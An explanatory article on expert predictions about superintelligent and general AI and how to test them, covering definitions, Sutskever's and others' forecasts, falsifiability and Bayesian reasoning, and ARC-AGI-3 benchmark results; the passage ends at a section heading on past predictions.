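# Expert predictions about superintelligent AI and how to assess them

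## What have experts predicted about superintelligent AI?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Existing systems already surpass people at many tasks, such as chess, but none surpasses them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have written about superintelligence since the 1960s, and companies now plan to build it, including Safe Superintelligence Inc., which was founded for that purpose.

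Experts have made predictions about when superintelligent AI will arrive and what it will be like, including whether it will be self-aware, whether it will pursue its own goals, and whether people will be able to foresee what it does. They disagree on all of these questions and often use the same words to mean different things.

### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest widely cited definition of superintelligent AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent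 machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reference page by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, gives the usual definition: a system is superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Without the words "virtually all", a chess engine would qualify. Bostrom also described three ways a system could meet this definition. It could think as people do but much faster, combine a great many lesser minds, or think in a qualitatively better way. These three kinds of system would presumably be very different to deal with.

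Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It roughly means an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but there is no agreement on a more precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human team checked it. Five of the definitions show how much they differ.

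| Definition | What the system must do | Must it be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems"; other versions leave this out |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions, as well as a typical worker | Not stated |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the best professionals, including learning new skills | Not stated |
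| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities | No |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods | Yes |

Even a single term can change meaning. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as matching a typical human in most professions and in another as outperforming humans at every task.

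Cognitive equivalence is the definition that comes with a ready-made measure. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where they give AI systems adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps, and stronger models have come out since. Researchers call present AI "jagged" because it scores high in some abilities and very low in others. But the definition leaves out autonomous agency, which many predictions depend on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out this omission, and also that the definition does not specify whether a system that performs well only when prompted should count as AGI.

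That omission matters when reading forecasts, because "AGI will be an agent" is true by definition under the last definition in the table, but is a prediction that could be false under cognitive equivalence.

### Arrival, character and the vocabulary of forecasting

Good's paper contains both an arrival forecast, which is a prediction of when a kind of AI will exist, and a character forecast, which is a prediction of what it will be like. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that the machine would probably be based on a very large artificial neural network, that it would handle language very well, and that its makers would educate it partly by positive and negative reinforcement, much as people teach children. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters might link its artificial neurons.

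The century ended without a superintelligent machine, so the forecast of when it would arrive was wrong. The forecasts about what it would be like are still open because nobody has built one, although large neural networks with strong language abilities and some reinforcement learning are a fair description of today's leading systems. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the date and broadly right about the kind of machine, and presumably the reverse.

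Sarma and colleagues also distinguish arrival forecasts by stage, because a capability may first exist inside the company that developed it, then spread into products and workplaces, and only later affect productivity or employment. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The choice of which milestone to forecast can change the predicted date more than any disagreement about technology. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence.

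A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, rather than a yes or no. Suppose a weather forecaster announces each evening how likely rain is the next day. Scoring her forecasts requires resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Rain might be defined as at least one millimetre in the airport gauge between midnight and midnight. She is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often it rains. If she said "70 per cent" on a hundred evenings, it should have rained on about seventy of the days that followed. If it rained on only forty, she was overconfident. A single wet day tells us almost nothing about her skill.

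These forecasting methods are hard to apply to AGI because it will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues note that even experts who know a lot about AI systems can't have a track record of predicting AGI. They also note a drawback of good resolution criteria. A forecasting website has to define "reaching AGI" in a way that a judge can verify, and that definition is usually narrower and easier to meet, so the predicted dates are probably earlier than they would be for the broader idea.

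### Sutskever's talk of December 2024

On 13 December 2024, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever made an unusually short and bold forecast about the character of superintelligent AI. He was speaking in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which was honouring a paper he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Sutskever helped to start the current era of AI as a co-author of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

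Most of the talk was about past progress, which had come from pre-training, in which developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reported for Reuters that Sutskever said pre-training would "unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while the supply of data does not, as "we have but one internet". Sutskever then said that the field was obviously heading towards superintelligence, though Dastin added that some disagree. Sutskever said superintelligence would be qualitatively different from present systems, and he wanted to give the audience some intuition of how. This passage, preserved in the near-verbatim transcript *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, lasts only a few minutes and contains five claims.

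He began with agency, the capacity to pursue goals over many steps and adjust plans without being told each step. He started to say that present systems were not agents in any meaningful sense, then corrected himself and called them "very very slightly agentic". He predicted that future systems would be agents in a real way, but his only argument for this was the current trend.

Sutskever did give an argument for his claim that a system becomes less predictable the more it reasons. The 2014 paper had rested on the idea that a ten-layer network could do whatever a person can do in a fraction of a second. People do such quick tasks by intuition, and Sutskever seems to think that a machine copying human intuition will rarely surprise humans. Reasoning goes beyond intuition, and his example was chess, where the best programs make moves that the best human players cannot foresee. Dastin's report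 also mentions the surprising 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, but that example appears to be Dastin's own. Chess is a single example from a closed game with fixed rules, so it gives only weak support to a claim about reasoning in general.

Sutskever also predicted that superintelligent systems would understand things from limited data, something current AI does poorly. He said the best available learning methods need about as many data points as the network has adjustable parameters, and that humans do much better. As a reason to think a different kind of scaling is possible, he noted that brain size rises with body size along a steady line across mammals, but that the line has a different slope among hominids, the close relatives of modern humans. This shows that the way brains scale has changed at least once, but it is little evidence of whether engineers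 will find a similar change for AI.

He added that the systems "will not get confused". The chatbots of 2024 got superhuman scores on tests but made mistakes on simple things, and he admitted that it was unclear how to reconcile the two.

The last property Sutskever predicted was self-awareness, which he justified in about a sentence: "because why not", since self-awareness is useful and we ourselves are parts of our own world models. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict what will happen next. This argument can be extended: a system's actions change the world, so it will predict badly if its world model leaves itself out. If this is right, it supports self-awareness in a thin sense, meaning a working representation of what the system is and what it can do. It does not show that the system would have phenomenal consciousness, or subjective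 experience, and Sutskever did not claim in the talk that it did.

Two of the five claims, limited data and freedom from confusion, describe the removal of known defects. The other three describe traits that might make a system harder to live with, and he left the audience to imagine the trouble as "an exercise". He gave no probability, date or mechanism for any of the five claims. He said "I'm not saying how", only that it would happen "sooner or later". Moments later, he said that predicting the future is definitely impossible.

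### What he said a year later

Sutskever was less guarded about dates in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview transcript that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Patel asked when he expected a system that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045.

Two years before, Fortune (2023) had reported his belief that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. The two predictions are compatible, because "could happen within ten years" describes a possibility, and the 2025 range may well have been his idea of the likely span. In an earlier interview with Patel, he had hesitated to name any number, saying that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He drew a comparison with self-driving cars, which look as if they can do everything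 long before they are reliable.

The target of the prediction had also changed. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the term AGI arose mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could only play chess, and that it sets too high a standard. A human being is not an AGI by that standard, since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning on the job. He wants to build something closer to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but ignorant, that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition on its first day at work, but it might some years later. Anyone scoring the "5 to 20" year prediction would have to decide which of those moments counts, because the interview does not make this clear.

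He said that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the field was back in an "age of research" after roughly five years of scaling up. In his view, the models of the day lacked reliable generalisation, the ability to carry what one has learned over to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats everyone at it, but then has a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. Asked what the missing principle might be, he said he had opinions that he could not discuss freely. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his forecast more likely to be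 right but harder to check, since continued progress no longer counts against it. His own company is pursuing a different technical approach, which gives him a stake in the diagnosis.

He also suggested that companies should try to build an AI that cares about sentient life, and that this might be easier than building one that cares about humans alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". Sentience usually means the capacity to feel, so this is a stronger claim than his claim about self-awareness in the 2024 talk. He assumed that the AI would be sentient and did not argue for it. He did argue that, because people seem to understand others with the same mental circuits they use to understand themselves, a sentient machine might come to care about other sentient beings in a similar way.

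He had become, if anything, more tentative about agency. He said that perhaps the answer is not to build a reinforcement-learning agent "in the usual sense", meaning one that single-mindedly pursues a reward. Human beings pursue one reward, tire of it and turn to another. He thought it possible to have many superintelligent systems that are each narrow, and he wanted some cap on the power of the strongest. He was now treating the character of a superintelligence as partly a matter of what its makers choose, whereas in the 2024 talk he had presented it as something that was simply coming.

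### Other pictures of advanced AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools. According to a course summary from Aalborg University, their view implies that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

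This has some historical support. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But they also point out that software spreads much faster than wiring, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Slow deployment would not, in any case, show that the systems themselves lack agency or self-awareness. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. This makes it hard to assess, because evidence cannot refute a prescription and the prediction covers "the foreseeable future", which has no end date. They still stand by the thesis, and in a note on their own copy of *AI as Normal Technology* they announce a companion guide from September 2025 and a book that expands the same ideas.

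Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects very capable machines but thinks the field is pursuing the wrong goal. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human intelligence is not general. The paper gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary computer programs. It argues that we feel general because we cannot see our blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

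Instead of AGI, the paper proposes an AI that could learn to outdo people at every important task they perform and also fill gaps where humans have no skill. It predicts that such an AI will come through specialisation, using systems that learn from raw data without human labels and plan with a world model. It supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including endless ones that nobody will ever face, so it leaves room for a single system that is excellent at everything people care about. The paper sets aside whether such an AI would have experiences because the question offers "no falsifiable test for engineering progress".

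LeCun has argued for world models since at least 2022, so the 2026 paper restates his position under a new name and with a sharper definition. Sutskever moved closer to that position, and by late 2025 both men held that humans are not general intelligences, that learning quickly matters more than already having many skills, and that the prevailing approach to AI lacks something basic. They still differ on inner life, which Sutskever predicts AI will have and the paper does not discuss.

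Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also dislikes the term AGI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) uses the term "powerful AI" instead and defines it by its abilities. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself. Millions of copies could run at once, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He expected it to resemble today's language models in form, whereas Sutskever and LeCun both look for a new principle. He kept the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

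Amodei's powerful AI is an agent in the way a capable employee is. Somebody gives it a task, and it works out the steps and asks questions when it needs to. The definition does not require the system to have goals of its own and does not mention self-awareness. An observer with enough access could check most of the items on his list, such as the length of the tasks or the number of copies, without forming a view about the system's subjective experience.

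## How can a claim about the character of a future AI be made testable?

Sutskever said that the changes he foresaw, including self-aware AI, would come "sooner or later". A single self-aware system would prove that prediction right, but no amount of waiting could prove it wrong, because he gave no date. If AI systems are still not self-aware in 2050, he can say that they will be later.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that falsifiability separates scientific claims from other kinds. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) borrow this idea in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, where they count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They reason that a prediction is useful only if people who believe it expect to see something different from people who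 don't. They don't claim that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless.

A claim about a future AI is easier to test if it includes a deadline. "Some company will sell a self-aware system by the end of 2035" can be shown false on 1 January 2036, provided people have agreed on how to recognise self-awareness. Without that agreement, they could still dispute whether such a system had been sold.

Many character forecasts are also conditional. "Superintelligence will be self-aware" means that if anyone builds a superintelligence, it will be self-aware. One superintelligence without self-awareness would refute this, so the forecast is falsifiable in principle. But nobody can test it until a superintelligence exists, and by then it has lost most of its use as a warning. Getting an answer earlier requires a related claim about systems that will exist sooner.

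### Claims that are true by definition

People can also protect a claim from refutation by how they define its terms. Suppose a company builds a system that outdoes the best humans at every mental task but does nothing between requests. Someone who had predicted that superintelligence will be agentic could admit they were wrong, or they could reply that such a passive system isn't really a superintelligence. That reply makes the prediction true by definition, so no machine could ever count against it.

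A claim about a future AI's character can be made testable by defining the AI without mentioning the predicted trait. Sarma and colleagues do this for AGI by working mainly with a definition based on measurable task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit".

This doesn't remove the problem completely. Some of the cognitive tasks that a superintelligence must do well, such as running a research project for a year, require pursuing a goal over many steps, so the definition already implies some agency. It leaves open whether the system would choose goals that nobody gave it, or act when nobody asked. A forecast of agency needs to be about one of these to have any content.

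A prediction about learning speed can also be true by definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a well-known series of reasoning tests, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it can't test the prediction that AGI will learn as efficiently as a human, because a system that didn't would not count as AGI.

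### A toolbox from 2014

Armstrong and his co-authors wanted a way to get something testable out of almost any statement about AI. They begin by sorting predictions into four types:

1. Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone.
2. Scenarios are conditional, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
3. Plans are conditional on someone trying, for example that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI.
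4. "Issues and metastatements" are claims about obstacles, or about AI in general, such as that AI systems will tend to behave in certain ways.

Most character forecasts belong to the last type, which is the least tied to a date and a measurement. The types overlap, according to the paper. The next step is to ask what supports a prediction, which is a better guide than its type to how far to trust it. The paper lists six kinds of support, and Sutskever's talk contains examples of four.

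| Kind of support | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Derives the outcome from known causes | A physicist calculating where a ball will land |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining it | Sutskever on agency |
| Outside view | Groups the case with similar ones and expects the same pattern | Sutskever's step from chess programs to reasoning in general |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts | A system's picture of the world should include the system, so it will be self-aware |
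| Expert judgement | Uses a specialist's feel for the subject to bridge gaps in the argument | Sutskever's claim that confusion will disappear |
| Non-expert judgement | Does the same without relevant training | A famous physicist's opinion on AI |

None of the five claims in the talk rests on a causal model. That doesn't make them wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues found in their case studies that predictions based on models did better than those based on expert intuition alone.

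They then extract a falsifiable core from the claim. One of their examples is an argument the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. Lucas started from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence in this system". If the system is consistent, it contains no such proof, so the sentence is true. Lucas held that a human can see that it is true and a machine cannot, and concluded that AI is impossible.

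Lucas's argument is very hard to test because it sets no limit on what a machine can do. A machine could pass every examination ever written without affecting his conclusion. But the intuition behind the argument seems to be that self-referential sentences cause trouble for machines, and the paper derives a weaker, empirical prediction from this: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". Researchers can investigate that prediction, but it still needs work because it gives no measure of "a problem" and every system has some trouble with something.

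The next tool is to look for hidden assumptions. Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, and Lucas pictures a machine as an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms. Human beings contradict themselves, notice some of the contradictions and carry on, and a real program doesn't know everything that follows from its axioms either. So Lucas has to assume that a real program resembles the ideal reasoner more than it resembles a person. The paper leaves open whether he is right, but identifying the assumption lets people who disagree about his conclusion argue about one fairly narrow question instead of the nature of the mind.

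John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is harder to test. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following written instructions. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer program could behave exactly as if it understood, without understanding anything, so nothing a program did could prove him wrong.

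Armstrong and his colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions around the argument:

1. Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who build AI out of hand-written symbols with suggestive labels, such as "block" or "pick up", are wrong to credit their programs with understanding, and their approach will fail.
3. A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind in software, other things being equal.

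They judged the first two correct because the field had moved away from hand-written symbols. That move fits the prediction about symbols, but it is poor evidence that philosophy helped anyone to build anything, and a claim that something "may help" is almost impossible to get wrong. They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. It is still hard to judge, because today's leading systems are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that run as ordinary software on ordinary chips. Under Searle's argument they count as programs, so the software approach is well ahead. But that approach has also received nearly all the money, so the comparison is not a fair one.

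The Searle example also shows that an extracted prediction can fail to test the original claim. An outright win by the software team wouldn't refute Searle, because he never said that a program couldn't perform. Armstrong and colleagues admit that an author may reject the prediction that others extract, and they warn against using the method to strengthen arguments one likes or weaken those one dislikes. They note that Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning debates opens with the trick of stretching an opponent's claim. The aim should be the most reasonable falsifiable version, which is often much weaker than the original seemed. Their example is a 2009 argument by Bruce Edmonds that seems to rule out AI. It relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, so it has the same gap as the argument that LeCun and his co-authors based on it.

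The same risk applies to Sutskever's claim about self-awareness. A testable part of it is that future systems will describe their own abilities accurately. If he also meant conscious experience, as his later remark about sentience suggests, the test leaves out the part most people would care about.

The last tool is for predictions that rest on a trend. A trend has no stated causes to examine, so the paper proposes a "counterfactual resiliency check", which means imagining that history had gone slightly differently and considering whether the trend would still have held. The economist Robin Hanson has used the spacing of past transformations, including farming and industry, to predict when the next one will come. But if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry might have come much later, so the spacing looks like an accident. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number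 of transistors on a chip, holds up better under this check. It is hard to imagine a modern technological civilisation in which it fails, except perhaps one without free markets, in which case we have learned that the prediction assumes free markets. The method depends on guesses about histories that never happened, and its inventors call it new and unrefined.

This approach works rather well on the claim about agency, for which Sutskever offered only the current trend. If customers had wanted chatbots that only answer questions, or courts had made companies pay for every mistake an agent made, companies would probably have put far less effort into agents, and the trend would be flatter. The trend therefore seems to depend on what companies choose to build. It may well continue, but it is weak evidence that intelligence leads to agency.

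### Evidence that falls short of refutation

Only an observation that a claim rules out can strictly falsify it. Forecasts about an AI's character seldom rule anything out completely, and most evidence only makes them somewhat more or less likely. The alternative is to estimate how much more likely an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives how much the observation should change our confidence in the claim.

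Suppose someone gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. They then observe something that was 90 per cent likely if the claim is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. Picture 100 claims in this position, 50 true and 50 false. The observation will turn up for 45 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Of the 75 claims for which it turns up, 45 are true, which is 60 per cent. Written out:

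P(claim given evidence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

So an observation that the claim strongly predicted moved belief by only ten points, because it was quite likely even if the claim were false. If it had been only 9 per cent likely in that case, the same calculation would give 91 per cent. People can easily notice that news is just what a theory predicts and forget to ask whether the theory's opponents would have predicted it too.

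The observation fails to appear for 5 of the 50 true claims and 20 of the 50 false ones, so its absence lowers belief in the claim from 50 to 20 per cent. This 30-point fall is larger than the 10-point rise when the observation does appear.

Five observations of the original kind would raise belief to 88 per cent if they were independent, but they seldom are. Five models from companies that copy each other's methods are closer to one observation than to five.

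With this approach, even a period without confirmation counts as some evidence against the claim, as long as the forecaster gives probabilities for different dates. Suppose she says that, if her claim is true, it has an even chance of being confirmed by 2035. If 2035 passes without confirmation, a 50 per cent belief in the claim should fall to 33 per cent. A forecast of "sooner or later" includes no such probability, so nobody can work out how much a year without confirmation should lower the belief.

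The 90 and the 60 are judgements rather than measurements, so a determined advocate can choose convenient ones. But once they are stated, a critic can challenge a particular number, usually the probability that the same thing would have happened if the claim were false.

That number is high for any trait that companies build in on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September 2026, begins its list of what the model does best with computer use and browsing. These are the skills of an agent, and OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to develop them. If the claim that intelligence by itself brings agency is true, the chance of seeing capable agents on sale in 2026 might be 98 per cent. If it is false, the chance might still be 93 per cent, because companies would have wanted agents and trained their models accordingly. On those numbers, seeing such agents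 on sale raises confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 51.

Better evidence would be a trait that appeared when nobody had trained for it, or that survived attempts to remove it. Such an observation might be only 30 per cent likely if the claim is true and 3 per cent likely if it is false, but it would then raise belief in the claim from 50 to 91 per cent. It is hard to be sure that nobody trained for a trait, because developers don't know everything their training rewards. None of this affects the plain forecast that future systems will be agents, which comes true if companies build agents for any reason.

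### A worked example: learning from limited data

Sutskever's claim about understanding things from limited data is probably the easiest of his five to turn into a test, because people can count data. Anyone designing the test first has to decide which data he meant. In the talk he complained about the data needed to train a system from scratch, but he has also talked about people who pick up new skills quickly. An adult who learns an unfamiliar board game in ten minutes has used very little data on the game itself, but she also draws on decades of earlier experience. A machine could match her on the game and still have needed vastly more data to reach that point.

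Learning an unfamiliar game is easier to measure. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures it directly with small turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can use at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. They have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The games use basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge is little help.

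The foundation counts how many actions a player needs to finish each level on first meeting the game. It compares an AI's count with the median count of the human testers who completed that level, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI scores 25 per cent on a level if it needs twice as many actions as the human, and 1 per cent if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more because they build on what the player should have learned. An AI that needs fewer actions than the human gets a little extra credit, but its score for a whole game can't go above 100 per cent.

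A testable version of the claim, written as if in March 2026, might read, "By 31 December 2026, at least one general-purpose model on public sale will score 95 per cent or more on ARC-AGI-3 games it has never seen." This has a measure, a threshold and a date, and it is wrong if no model has reached that score when the year ends. It also assumes that existing models can stand in for a superintelligence. Nobody registered this prediction at the time, and anyone writing it now knows the scores, so Sutskever earns no credit or blame from the outcome. The example only shows how much a test of the claim depends on its wording.

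In March the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual competition, gives the later scores under the standard setup. The table's adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't label the setup but matches the known adapted scores of other models.

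| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | none published |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, which engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The March setup was similar, since only the model's own reply passed from one turn to the next. The adapted setup uses features from the developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

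So the prediction succeeded in September under the adapted setup but was still failing in November under the standard one. Because it didn't specify a setup, two honest judges could give opposite verdicts. The argument for the adapted setup is that a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move plays with a handicap no person has. But the standard setup treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

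The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* sums up the difference as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score". That is fair, but the headline goes too far, because the model had to improve as well, and the standard scores show that it did. Later spring models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its long conversations tripled its score. OpenAI itself called the starting score low, so those settings presumably left the model far short of 99.9 per cent.

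A single score can also hide differences in how a model learns. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent could mean that it finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or that it played most levels very well and never finished the others. Scores are also capped, so they don't show how far a model has gone past the baseline. In the adapted setup at its maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6 per cent, but it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

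Before the launch, the ARC Prize team expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. They thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. Within six months, this turned out to be wrong. They now describe a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has grasped how a game works plays it about as efficiently as people do. Their forecast about the character of AI had a clear measure, and they knew the test better than anyone.

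The foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For many games, six or more did. The human baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A typical member of the public would therefore score below 100 per cent, and a model that scores 100 per cent is better at these games than most people.

### How much the result supports the claim

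A broader claim is that leading models can now learn unfamiliar skills in general as efficiently as people. If this is true, a score close to 100 per cent is very likely. The dispute is over how likely that score would be if the claim were false, and the main worry is that models could reach it by practising on similar games.

The foundation believes developers trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier tests, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until there are millions of examples. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, though the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published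 only 25 games and made the private ones deliberately different and harder. This makes practice less useful, but companies still had a strong incentive to try because they could advertise a high score, as OpenAI did when it included its 99.9 per cent in the launch announcement.

Suppose such a score is 90 per cent likely if the broader claim is true, and two people each start out 50 per cent confident in that claim. One thinks practice without any general ability would produce the score 40 per cent of the time, and should move to 69 per cent. The other thinks it would do so 80 per cent of the time, and should move only to 53 per cent. They agree about the score but disagree about the training, which outsiders can't inspect.

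*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a publicly documented entry to the foundation's competition that ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The system tries short sequences of actions, then records in its own files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It is not trained on the test games, so it learns about each game only while playing it. That is some reason to think that real learning improves scores on these games. But the system was designed for this test, and one submitted version used weights that had received extra reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about learning anywhere else.

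Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. If so, part of the rise in scores since March came from models getting better at seeing the board rather than learning faster. The foundation had rejected this explanation in *ARC-AGI-3*, citing a variant of one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a hand-built harness. It reasoned that the model must have been able to see the images well enough, since their format was the same in both cases. This is a decent argument for that game, but on another the model scored zero with and without the harness, which is compatible with either view.

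Even a perfect score leaves much of Sutskever's claim untested. The games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal. People were supposed to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes. Learning to be a doctor, one of his examples, takes years and involves other people, unreliable information and changing goals. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't check whether a model remembers a skill a month later. It also counts actions but not reasoning, so a model can reason at length before each move without penalty. Astra's 99.9 per cent score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and according to Faisal, its next test, planned for early 2027, will assess whether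 systems can come up with new ideas.

ARC-AGI-3 also can't settle Sutskever's original complaint about training from scratch, because every model in the table was trained on an enormous amount of text before it played its first game. That complaint needs a separate test, such as the prediction that by the end of 2035, someone will train a system on no more language than a person encounters in twenty years, and it will match educated adults on a broad set of mental tests agreed beforehand. The prediction is wrong if every system that reaches that standard by the deadline needed far more language, even if those systems play unfamiliar games well.

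## How reliable have predictions of the arrival date been?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the early decades of computing, and many of those dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists all three predictions next to Good's forecast for the twentieth century. Its makers set out to collect failures, so the list doesn't show how often forecasters are wrong.

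### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

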